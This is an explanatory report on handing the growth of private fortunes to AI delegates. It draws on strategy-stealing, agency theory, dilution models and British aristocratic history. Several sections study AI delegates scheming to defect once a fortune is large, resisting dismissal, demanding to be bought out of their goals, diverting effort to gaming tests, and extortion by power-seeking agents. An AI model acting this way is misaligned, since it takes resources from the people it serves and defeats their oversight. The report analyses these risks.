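A satiable owner could also leave the competition and sell their prospects to someone who values them more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example with two great powers. Each has 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If both have logarithmic utility, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, the square root of 10,000 × 1. Both would therefore much prefer to agree in advance on 5,000 each.

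The gap is far wider when one party is satiable. If its utility is 1 − e^(−w), with w in the same units, the gamble is worth only 1.7 units to it, while a party with linear utility would value the same gamble at about 5,000. Any price between these leaves both better off, so a poorly advised satiable seller might also give up an even chance of nearly everything for two units.

Private individuals could make similar deals. In one of Forethought's cases, neither Annie nor Bob knows whether governments will someday auction stars or sunlight to private owners. Bob, the more cautious of the two, promises Annie part of his gains if the auction happens, and she guarantees him a minimum if it doesn't. Like insurance, such deals work only while the outcome is uncertain. In the great-power example, an even split appeals to both sides only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and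 92%.

Trades based on different tastes can work without uncertainty. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical trade in which people with ordinary moral views get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, get every other reachable galaxy. Both groups then get close to the best future they can imagine. Bargaining early may still be better, because once people are very rich, their hard-to-satisfy wants may be the only ones left to bargain over.

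The deal is weakest after the sale, when the buyer is far stronger than the seller. Forethought notes, in discussing great powers, that a party has a strong reason to break a deal if it is confident that doing so would let it take most of the resources. One remedy is for both sides to grow in step, watch each other and retaliate against small breaches, so that no single breach is decisive. But a satiable party that does this keeps the share it wanted to sell.

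Individuals can turn to courts, but it is unclear whether courts would enforce a promise of future income on this scale, and escrow can't hold a fortune that doesn't exist yet. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the same proposal, adds that early deals let people commit before they are wise enough to do so, possibly in a world where nobody can earn back a lost fortune by working. It suggests requiring people to show they understand the terms and capping the fraction of future resources they can stake. An owner under such a cap could sell only part of the share and would still need a delegate to grow the rest.

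### Christiano's argument that humans can keep up

To keep their share, owners need delegates that can do whatever a rival's can. The assumption that they have such delegates is called the strategy-stealing assumption, a name that comes from the mathematics of games. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy too.

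In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to a world in which AIs with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AIs, there are 100 equal parties. If every human group can gain influence as effectively as the AIs can, then by symmetry each party can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and humans together can expect 99%. The argument goes back to Jessica Taylor's work on games in which the total winnings are fixed.

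The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money, for example, is much more flexible than a machine that can only make paperclips. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they will want, and their delegate doesn't have to know either if the influence it acquires is flexible. In the comments under the post, Christiano suggested instructing the delegate to make money and ensure that the owner stays in control of the company and its profits or, better, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

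Christiano thought the assumption plausible mainly because so much influence comes from resources. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. He also thought that today's decisions barely affect how much there will be to divide. Colonising space sooner would increase the total, but only by a few decades' worth over billions of years. Today's decisions therefore mostly affect how much weight each party's preferences get.

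Some strategies are harder to copy. For example, a group can gain by working mainly with people who share its values, but only a group whose values are at least as common can do the same. A majority can therefore copy a minority that does this, but satiable owners would be at a disadvantage if they are the minority among the rich.

A satiable owner's delegate can copy a rival's moves and still not give the owner what it wants, because the argument is about *expected* influence. Suppose the 100 equal parties fight until one owns everything. Each has a 1% chance of winning, so each still has an expected share of 1%, and the argument holds. An insatiable party with linear utility would be indifferent between that fight and a guaranteed 1%. But a satiable party that could live well on 1% would face a 99% chance of losing everything.

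### Where copying fails

Christiano listed many ways the assumption could be false. Several arise because some goals are easier to delegate than others. People can more easily build an AI or an institution to pursue a goal whose results anyone can check, and large groups can more easily coordinate around a simple goal. A satiable owner who orders growth partly avoids this problem, since an accountant can check the balance, but it is much harder to check whether the delegate will ever hand the money over.

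Humans also have to stay alive and sane while they work out what they want, in a world that may be full of skilled persuaders. In real competition, the total winnings aren't fixed. Some groups may want others to have less, and small groups can leave larger ones to pay for things everyone needs, such as preventing extinction.

People also care about many things besides long-run influence, especially satiable people. Christiano answered this by counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less than average about the long term then carry less weight, which may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage but doesn't change the competition after that. This reasoning works for an owner who sets aside a fixed sum for spending and lets the rest compound. It is too optimistic for an owner who spends a percentage of their wealth each year, because that owner's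 disadvantage keeps growing.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's value, if people would on reflection have cared more about the long term. Dai also doubted that an AI which defers to its user's short-term preferences could compete with one that doesn't, because users make mistakes and can't follow subtle strategies. Christiano answered that the delegate's view of which resources are worth having would reflect everything the unaligned AIs know. The owner wouldn't have to understand the strategy but would have to trust it, and a contented owner has little reason to examine it closely.

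In the same exchange, Christiano conceded a possible failure that he thought probably belonged in the post. People might entrust their wealth to an AI with goals of its own because doing so "seemed like a good idea at the time". Many owners might do this even if engineers knew how to build a loyal AI. This is worse than opting out of the competition. If owners of a third of human wealth opted out, they would fall behind but keep what they have, whereas if they entrusted it to such an AI, it would be used for somebody else's goals.

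Satiable owners are especially vulnerable to threats. The table shows how much each owner would pay to escape a 1% chance of losing everything, using the levelling-off function for the satiable owner and a straight line for the insatiable one.

| Wealth | Satiable owner would pay | Linear owner would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| $50 million | $9 million | $0.5 million |
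| $100 million | $54 million | $1 million |
| $500 million | $454 million | $5 million |

However rich they become, satiable owners would give up everything above about $46 million to remove the risk, so growth would mostly enrich whoever could make a credible threat. Forethought warns more generally that people could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. An owner could order the delegate never to pay, as an insatiable rival might, but would then face the risk that somebody tests the order.

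### Rivals that value expansion itself

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith added to the list of failures. A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when good agents are not. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents would consider bad in itself. Good agents may also have to protect frail human bodies. A rival may save money by not caring whether its successors share its values, or gain time by not stopping to reflect. Some values may also be easier to persuade people of.

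He worried most about what he called "locusts", agents that want to expand and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to conserve matter, because it needs matter to make them. An agent that values expansion might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would destroy it by copying that strategy.

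Coordination solves many other competitive problems. Suppose two parties are racing to settle space, and each burns a fifth of the resources it reaches to keep up with the other. If both want the resources for something else, they gain by agreeing to slow down, and the only difficulty is enforcing the agreement. An agent that values the race itself gains nothing from the agreement, because it would give up what it wants in exchange for resources it would only have burned. The same applies to arms races if the rival likes building weapons.

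Carlsmith admitted that the example was slightly unfair, since he could pick whichever rival would do the most damage, and it would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over one's own. But he also saw a gradual pressure toward such values, because agents that begin to value power or growth for its own sake may do better than those that value it only as a means. That pressure could also affect growth-seeking delegates, including ones that at first grew a fortune only because the owner asked.

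One person replied to the talk that defence is probably easier than attack in space, because distances are so great that whoever reaches a place first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker uses far more. They put the probability of this at about 80%, and estimated that leaving expansion-minded agents unchecked would reduce the future's value by roughly 20% on average. They also noted that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. Someone might also learn to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Carlsmith was struck by how confident people are about space warfare.

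If defence is easy, satiable owners have the least to fear from such rivals. When the rivals burn galaxies, utilitarians lose resources they would have used, but someone who wants a comfortable life in one solar system loses almost nothing. If attack is easy, satiable owners need more than a modest fortune, because they have to match the rivals' weapons.

### Whether competition wears values away

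All of this assumes that competition disadvantages anyone who wants anything besides power. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that it need not. Plankton have long competed severely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. Human values also developed through competition. Affection and friendship help people cooperate, anger leads them to punish cheats, and groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't.

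Millidge set out the conditions for this to work. The parties need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They need to gain from trade, communicate well, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also be unable to work out the best moment to cheat in every case, which is why rules such as "don't steal" are useful.

Advanced AIs might not meet these conditions. Some could become far stronger than the rest, although Millidge stressed that being more powerful than any other agent is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined. Some might have a single goal and little to trade. Others might calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. One commenter objected that even if AIs developed trust and reputation among themselves, they might not include humans. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing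 only companies would be worthless to us.

The condition of roughly equal power gives satiable owners another reason to order growth. An owner whose share has shrunk to almost nothing has little to offer a coalition, and the others would lose little by cheating that owner.

Millidge also argued that an AI could expand by sending out copies of itself, a strategy human owners may be unable to match. On this account, empires stopped growing largely because rulers had to delegate. A pharaoh who wanted more land had to send a general, who might seize the throne, and then appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could stay in constant contact with its copy, while a human owner would still have to rely on someone else.

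## What theory says about the loyalty of an agent who manages growing wealth

In 1776, Adam Smith argued that the directors of a joint-stock company manage other people's money, so they cannot be expected to watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. He compared them to a rich man's stewards, who think small sums are beneath their master's honour and readily excuse themselves from looking after them. Economists now call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the owner and the agent is whoever acts on the owner's behalf.

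*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one person hires another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent won't always act in the owner's. One difficulty is hidden action. When a fund loses 10% in a bad year, the owner can't tell whether the manager was careless or unlucky. Another is hidden information. Managers may know that they are mediocre, or that a cheaper investment would have done as well.

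Owners respond by monitoring, which includes audits, budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. Agents can spend money on bonding, such as posting a deposit that the owner keeps if the agent steals. The harm that remains after both is the residual loss, and agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Suppose a perfectly loyal manager would earn $10 million a year on a $100 million fortune. If auditors cost $300,000, the deposit costs $100,000 and self-serving decisions still cost $600,000, agency costs are $1 million, a tenth of the return. Some loss remains even when everyone behaves sensibly, because at some point another dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar.

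A contented owner soon has little reason to watch the manager personally, because losses barely affect their utility. Under this report's utility function, which levels off as wealth grows, losing $1 million lowers the utility of an owner with $50 million by about 0.0007 units, and that of an owner with $5 million by ninety times as much. The contented owner can pay someone else to watch the manager, but that person is also an agent. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which a client relies on a wealth manager who relies on an AI system. If each of these two links loses 5% of the return, the client gets about 90% of it.

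Owners usually use pay to bring a human manager's interests closer to their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay doesn't work on an AI agent, which leaves human review and built-in limits. Loosening the limits reduces the need for review but raises the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong. However, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that while most people dislike work, developers may be able to design an AI agent that doesn't, so nobody would have to stop it from shirking.

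*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an AI's response to incentives as something to measure. It proposes continued service, retained memory and reputation as rewards in relationships that last for weeks, but a family fortune might need the same delegate for a century. A delegate that values its position has reason both to behave well and to resist dismissal.

### Contracts with gaps

An owner could avoid these problems with a contract that specified the right reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that people fail to foresee situations, find drafting expensive, or care about things that a court can't verify. AI developers have the same trouble when they specify what an AI system should pursue.

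In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function leaves out vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, because people read unwritten terms into a contract and expect blame or dismissal if they break them. An order to grow a fortune has many such gaps, since it might not mention bribing legislators or selling the family home. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution requires AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and that counts this condemnation against them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a legal duty of loyalty to the owner, and training AI agents to be unsure of the owner's goals so that they ask.

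Growth is also much easier to measure than a delegate's willingness to hand the money over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a finding by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from an unmeasurable one, so weaker rewards may be better. An owner who wants both growth and loyalty may therefore have to reward growth less strongly than would be best for growth alone. A rival that manages its own wealth doesn't have to make this compromise. The owner can test the delegate by withdrawing money now and then, but a disloyal delegate would give up small sums to keep control of large ones.

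Changing the agent's instructions later can also be expensive. When the parties to a contract discover that they should do something else, the agent can demand payment for agreeing to the change, and bargaining starts from the old contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that a sufficiently strategic AI might have to be "bought out" of its original goal. An owner who orders growth for thirty years and then wants to build hospitals could have to buy out the agent in this way.

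### Whether abler agents take more

In a 2019 scenario, Christiano imagined AI systems becoming very good at pursuing goals that people can measure. Advisers learn to make investors believe they are having an impact, and some systems seek influence for its own sake. Eventually, people can no longer recover if many automated systems fail together. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that research on agency problems does not support this fear.

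Hanson's argument is about agency rents, the extra that agents earn because owners and competing agents can't see everything an agent knows and does. He thought it plausible that rents grow in proportion to the work. AI agents that produced twice as much would then take twice as much, and the owner would still be better off. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a kingdom, and he doubted that cleverer managers would leave the child worse off.

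Some of the conditions that Hanson says make agency problems worse apply to a satiable owner with an AI delegate. Results are noisy, the owner is cautious, and copies of an AI may coordinate easily. But an AI that anyone can copy is not unique, so it should be easier to replace.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents betray their principals as much as they can get away with. If so, a young monarch is safe from a thieving regent only because courts or rival courtiers would punish the theft, and it is unclear whether any institution could punish a powerful AI.

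In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems would earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and end up with more influence than humans have. Theories of agency measure how much an agent takes but not what it does with the money afterwards, so if a servant saves up for a gun and shoots his employer, the murder doesn't count as a rent.

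Carlier and Davidson also doubted that we can learn much about AI from the existing models. They searched widely and found only two papers in which the owner reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the owner knows every action open to the agent, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results. In the comments, Hanson answered that people can make this complaint about any theory. He had claimed only that those who expect AI to be radically different should have to argue for it. Wei Dai questioned whether poor monitoring produces rents, since competition among agents for the job might eliminate them. Carlier and Davidson then weakened "will get some rents" to "could", though they thought competition would rarely be perfect enough to do this.

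The two sides disagree less than they appear to. If Hanson is right that rents grow in proportion to the work, owners get richer while delegates collect a steady fraction of the returns. But if the delegates save what they collect, their share of all wealth rises. Hanson accepted that AIs who earn and save could eventually control most capital, and called this a well-known concern, separate from Christiano's. For a satiable owner, whether delegates can own what they take therefore matters more than whether they take an unusual amount.

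### What newer models add

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and is much stronger than humans. In this model, the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave for a rival AI, and the AI is impatient. If humans can leave, competing AIs take less in order to keep them. A patient AI with no rivals takes only part of what humans produce, as a sensible autocrat does, because taking everything would leave less to take next year. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay in advance for goods that people would otherwise refuse to make.

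This is less reassuring for people who live on returns. A patient autocrat spares people who produce something, and refusing to work is a threat only if someone wants the work. In a fully automated economy, a contented owner may have nothing to offer except a legal claim. That leaves only two of Thompson's protections, punishment and the ability to move the money to another delegate.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and a task the owner doesn't want, such as scoring well on tests without solving the real problem. Each agent values both the firm's profit and the unwanted task, with diminishing returns on the latter. If even a little diversion is rewarding, the fraction of capacity the agent diverts is about ψ/(ψ + V), where ψ is how strongly it values the unwanted task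 and V is the expected income from useful AI work.

With ψ = 1 and V = 9, the agent diverts 10%. This falls to 5% if economic growth doubles V, and rises to 18% if the danger of a general disaster halves it. In Pinter's model, diversion itself makes a disaster more likely, so the economy can settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot. Wages counteract this feedback, because when agents divert more, firms need fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Full automation would remove the wage effect, and none of these effects would restrain an agent that didn't care about profit. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion, but this is weak evidence because it consists of AI systems' opinions about AI systems.

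*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that hiring a very capable agent with slightly wrong goals can be reasonable if it opens up better opportunities than the owner could reach alone. If the owner would earn 5% a year alone and the agent earns 10%, the owner gains from hiring it as long as less than half of the return is lost to the agent's disloyalty. But a capable agent can also get into dangerous situations the owner would never have faced, so a satiable owner would want to keep the money for basic needs out of its control.

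### Millidge's five arguments

Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans could not keep control of an AI economy by owning its capital. Its first example is the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost their dominance. Millidge gives five reasons to expect a similar outcome for human owners of AI capital.

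Before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland. Factories and railways then offered returns that land could not match. In an AI economy, the valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet, and people who own today's assets may be slow to switch. This argument applies most strongly to owners who do nothing, because an alert delegate would sell the old assets and buy the new ones.

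Millidge, like Trammell, expects that an owner who buys index funds to avoid guessing which investments will grow will miss much of the growth. Some new companies need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains. Ordinary savers can reach start-ups only through a chain of middlemen, such as a pension fund that invests in a venture fund, and each takes a cut. A delegate with good access to start-ups could do better, though that access may be expensive.

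To keep all the gains from growth, owners of capital would have to charge each user the most that user would pay. Suppose the going price for a loan is $100 and an AI-run business would have paid $150. The business keeps the other $50 and can invest it. Landlords could take nearly everything from tenant farmers because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory would earn. This argument assumes that AI systems can hold property. If the law gives whatever an AI earns to its human owner, the $50 moves from one human to another.

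Millidge concludes that the original owners can keep their position in a fast-growing economy only if they capture 100% of the value. Newcomers reinvest what they get, so their gains compound, and losing even 1% to them in each round would dilute the original owners' share toward zero.

Shareholders own small pieces of many companies and know little about any of them, while managers concentrate on one. With AI managers that think faster and coordinate better, owners could lose practical control long before they lost legal title. This principal-agent problem is the most serious objection to the delegation proposal, because hiring a better delegate widens the gap in knowledge.

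Millidge thought most people could still live far better than they do now, which would satisfy many satiable owners. Millidge proposed limiting AI agents to short tasks under human instruction and letting only humans pursue long-term plans. An AI that independently manages a fortune for a century is close to what Millidge wanted to prevent.

### How fast a leak dilutes a fortune

A simple model shows how much depends on the size of the leak. Suppose all wealth earns the same return and everyone reinvests. A fraction L of the return on the original owners' wealth goes to newcomers, and a fraction B of the return on newcomers' wealth comes back, perhaps through taxes or through shares in the newcomers' businesses. If s is the owners' share of all wealth and τ is the logarithm of total wealth, then

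ds/dτ = −Ls + B(1 − s)

If nothing comes back, B is zero and the owners' share halves every 1/L doublings of the economy. The table shows the share left to owners who start with everything after 20 doublings, when the economy is about a million times larger.

| Leak | Doublings until the share halves | Share after 20 doublings | Owners' wealth compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 87% | 910,000 times |
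| 5% | 20 | 50% | 520,000 times |
| 10% | 10 | 25% | 260,000 times |
| 25% | 4 | 3% | 33,000 times |
| 50% | 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |

Millidge is right that any permanent leak eventually takes the owners' share to zero if nothing flows back. But at 1% the decline is slow. The share halves after about 100 doublings of the economy, which take about 2,300 years at 3% annual growth and about 260 years at 30%. Growth might well stop first. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so energy use could double only about 44 times before it reached the Sun's full output, and the owners would still have 74% at that point.

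If owners capture 50% of new value, their share halves in 47 years at 3% growth and in about five at 30%. Millidge suggests that owners today probably capture less than half. If that is true and continues in an AI economy, the essay's timescale of a few economic generations would be about right.

If some money flows back to the owners, their share of all wealth instead settles at B/(L + B), where L is the percentage that leaks out and B is the percentage that comes back. With a 10% leak, owners end up with a third of all wealth if 5% comes back, and 9% if 1% does. A small tax on newcomers' returns could therefore protect a satiable population indefinitely, provided someone can still collect it.

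One reply to Millidge is that perfectly loyal delegates would leave the owners' share intact. If aristocrats had owned 90% of the capital and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, industrialisation would not have made them poorer relative to everyone else. In the model, L would be zero. This is the strategy-stealing assumption again, so the question becomes whether anyone can build such delegates.

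A satiable owner's relative wealth also depends on who the rival is. If an insatiable human uses the same kind of delegate and loses the same fraction, the two owners keep pace with each other while both lose ground to the delegates. An AI that invests for itself loses nothing this way. A satiable owner who monitors less may also lose more than an attentive owner. If the satiable owner loses 10% and the attentive one 5%, the satiable owner's relative wealth halves roughly once every 20 times the economy doubles.

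### Disloyalty as a yearly risk

An agent can lose its owner a little wealth steadily, but it can also change its goals and take everything at once. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), one difference from classical agency theory is that an AI agent can change after delegation. Developers may update it, and it may learn from its work.

Selection can cause drift even if no single machine changes. In Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, firms use AI to make both goods and more AI. Some machines have a flaw that makes them favour producing machines over producing goods. Hadfield and Koh summarise the result: if buyers can't perfectly tell these "mutant machines" from good ones, the mutants spread until human consumption falls to zero in every stable outcome. The model covers only where the economy ends up, so an owner can't use it to estimate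 how many years that would take.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of defecting each year and takes the whole fortune if it does. The chance that it is still loyal is 0.99^100, or 37%, after a century and 13% after two. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the figures are 90% and 82%. A 1% risk slows the growth of average wealth across many owners as much as a 1% annual fee. But a satiable owner minds the risk far more than the fee, because a defection would leave them with nothing.

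An owner can reduce the risk of losing everything by dividing the fortune among ten delegates, each managing enough to support the owner. If they defect independently, the chance of losing all ten within a century is 0.63^10, about 1%. But if all ten are copies of one AI model, they may have the same flaw and meet the conditions that trigger it at the same time. In the next table, each delegate's total risk stays at 1% a year, while the share of that risk from a cause that affects all ten at once varies.

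| Part of the yearly risk that is common to all ten | Chance of losing everything within a century |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1% |
| A tenth | 10% |
| Half | 39% |
| All | 63% |

Even a small shared risk matters, because adding delegates doesn't reduce it. Using copies also removes a safeguard, since a copy that audits another may overlook whatever the other overlooked. Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms use copies of the same agent, errors don't cancel out across the economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Delegates from different developers would be safer, but they could still share flaws if the developers use similar data and methods.

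Assuming a constant yearly risk of defection is optimistic. Suppose an owner thinks a new delegate is equally likely to be perfectly loyal or to have a 5% chance of defecting each year. After thirty years without trouble, the owner should be 82% confident that the delegate is loyal. But a delegate that was waiting until the fortune was large enough to be worth stealing would also have behaved perfectly for those thirty years. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this kind of concealment, which AI researchers call scheming, fits economists' existing theory of agents with hidden information, though fitting the theory doesn't make it easier to detect.

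### Delegates that want little

Salamon suggested that a modest reward could persuade an AI that wants little to cooperate. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, works out how AI developers might do this with their models. An AI might, for example, want a high score for its work or want its developers not to retire it. Redwood compares such wants to hunger, which is harmless in people who can eat without stealing.

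A delegate paid a fixed sum instead of a percentage takes a shrinking share of a growing fortune, just as a modest owner's spending does. The owner from the growth models starts with 100, earns 10% and spends 2 a year. Paying a delegate another 0.5 a year raises the capital needed to fund this spending forever from 20 to 25, so the owner's long-run wealth is 75% of a non-spending rival's instead of 80%. A delegate that takes 5% of the return also costs 0.5 in the first year, but its cut grows with the fortune and halves the owner's wealth relative to the rival's every 139 years.

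Redwood suggests finding the right payment by experiment. Developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and raise the reward until the AI is indifferent. They would then pay that reward as long as they don't catch the AI undermining them. An AI that wants only cheap things should then rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the payments will continue. If it is 95% confident, it needs a 94% chance of success. If it trusts the owner but thinks there is an even chance that the owner's heirs will stop paying, a chance of success just under 50% is enough.

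The bargain has other weaknesses. A satisfied AI might not try very hard, so Redwood would add a small bonus for good work. In investing, a bonus tied to results could make the delegate too cautious or too bold, depending on how the owner sets it. An AI may also conceal what it wants, or deny wanting anything, as Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did when Redwood tried the procedure.

The greatest danger is an AI with mixed motives. If small payments can satisfy 90% of its unwanted motivation and the other 10% is a desire for power, making those payments leaves the desire for power as the main unwanted motive, although the AI would still lose the payments if caught. Redwood doesn't expect this method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. An agent that has spent a century growing a fortune may have gained much of that power through the job.

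## Historical cases of owners who lived on rents and left management to others

Owners relied on managers long before anyone thought of handing a fortune to an AI system. These managers ranged from those who served the same family for generations to those who replaced the family they served. Four cases cover most of that range: British landowners and their stewards, absentee plantation owners in the Caribbean and their attorneys, the East India Company and its employees in Asia, and rulers who let others run their armies.

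Four cases can't establish much about causes. If loyalty depends on four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether anyone audits the manager, those conditions can combine in 16 ways, and history may have no good example of most of them. Successful owners are also easier to see than failed ones, because dukes who kept their money left country houses that people can still visit, while some bankrupt squires pulled theirs down. The managers in these cases were all humans who grew old, had families and reputations to protect, and usually knew only somewhat more than the owner did. An honest steward is therefore weak evidence that an AI delegate would be honest. Cases in which managers took control from owners are more informative, because an owner who can lose control to another human could presumably lose it to something more capable.

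### British landowners and their stewards

In 1873, about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in Britain, according to *The aristocratic elite* (2008), a historical essay on landowners and financiers. They rented most of it to tenant farmers and left management to stewards, later called land agents, who chose tenants, collected rents and kept accounts. Owners or their lawyers usually reviewed the accounts once a year. On the largest estates, a chief agent supervised the local agents.

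Stewards had little chance to take the estate itself, because a farm can't be hidden. An owner who thought the rents were too low could compare them with a neighbour's. Some stewards certainly stole, but historians don't blame them for the aristocracy's decline. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) summarises the standard explanations as falling farmland values, lavish spending and a disdain for commerce.

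A good agent could also move an owner's money into new industries. The Marquess of Stafford drew a large income from the Bridgewater Canal. In 1825, he bought about a fifth of the shares in the planned Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which would compete with the canal. His chief agent, James Loch, helped arrange the purchase.

The historian W. D. Rubinstein estimated how many landowners and how many other people died with fortunes of £1 million or more. *The aristocratic elite* gives his totals by period, and dividing each total by the length of its period changes how the figures should be interpreted.

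| Years of death | Landed millionaires | Other millionaires | Landed share | Landed, per decade | Other, per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1809–58 | 75 | 9 | 89% | 15 | 2 |
| 1858–79 | 33 | 30 | 52% | 16 | 14 |
| 1880–99 | 32 | 59 | 35% | 16 | 30 |

Landed millionaires died at a steady rate all century, while other millionaires became about 15 times as common, so landowners' share of the total fell. The essay treats the fall from 75 landed millionaires to 33 as a collapse, but the first period is more than twice as long as the second. The counts are rough because prices changed and much land passed to heirs through family settlements that the records omit.

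Incomes changed in a similar way. The number of businesspeople with annual profits of at least £10,000 rose from 338 in 1850 to 987 in 1880. In 1873, 866 landowners received that much in rent.

By 1928, landowners were a small minority of the very rich. Scott (2021), in *The anatomy of Britain’s inter-war super-rich*, used a tax office list of people with incomes above £50,000, roughly what £1 million of capital would yield. Landowners made up 9.4% of those whose source of wealth Scott could identify. The two richest dukes, Bedford and Westminster, came seventh and eighth, with about £350,000 a year each. Sir John Ellerman, a shipping owner whose father had left £600, came first with £1,553,000.

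### Whether the aristocracy owned the wrong capital

Millidge argues that the landed share fell because aristocrats owned farmland when factories and railways offered better returns. The timing supports this, since most of the fall came before 1900 and the top rate of inheritance tax reached 8% only in 1894. So British landowners lost most of their share through markets, before the state took much from them.

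Landowners also found it hard to buy into the best new businesses. When families floated their firms on the stock exchange in the 1890s, they often kept the voting shares and sold outsiders non-voting shares and debentures, which are loans to the company. Three-quarters of the people Scott identified as millionaires in 1928 played an active part in business. Their fortunes clustered in trades such as tobacco, brewing and shipping, where cartels and mergers kept competitors out. A landowner's agent could easily buy railway shares, but not a founder's stake in a brewery. Many landowners were also slow to switch, selling land mainly from 1919 onwards, after its price had fallen a long way.

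But Rubinstein's counts fit high spending by landowners just as well as bad investments. Landowners had great houses, dowries and younger sons to pay for. If most of them spent their rents while businesspeople reinvested their profits, the number of landed millionaires would have stayed roughly flat, as it did, and the number of other millionaires would have grown.

"Land" also covered very different assets. The Marquess of Bute owned coalfields and the docks at Cardiff, and the Duke of Westminster owned much of the most expensive part of London. From the 1860s, many landowners bought shares in the main railway lines, and by 1896 a quarter of all peers were company directors, though some firms wanted a lord mainly for the prestige of his title. Scott reports that the families who ceased to be very rich were mostly gentry and minor aristocrats. The wealthiest families usually remained very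 rich, often because they had begun to diversify in the nineteenth century.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* provides stronger evidence against Millidge's explanation. It uses all the available probate grants, official valuations of estates at death, for hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. Cheap imported food lowered farmland values from the 1870s, yet peers' average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression, in either absolute or relative terms. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. However, the study leaves out wealth held in family settlements, which included most of the land of many old families. It therefore shows that peers' other wealth held up well, but not what happened to the land.

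The later decline is a better test, because by then the peerage included many businessmen. If holding the wrong kind of capital had caused the decline, the businessmen should have done better than the old landed families. Instead, they started out much richer, lost more, and ended up about as wealthy as the landed families.

Tax reduced both kinds of fortune. The top rate on inheritances rose to 40% after the First World War and 80% after the Second. If a fortune passes to an heir every 30 years, a 40% tax at each death slows its growth as much as an annual fee of 1.7%, and an 80% tax as much as a fee of 5.4%. A rival that never dies doesn't pay such a tax. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of personal wealth before 1914 and less than 20% by the early 1980s, so the aristocracy lost wealth along with the rest of the rich.

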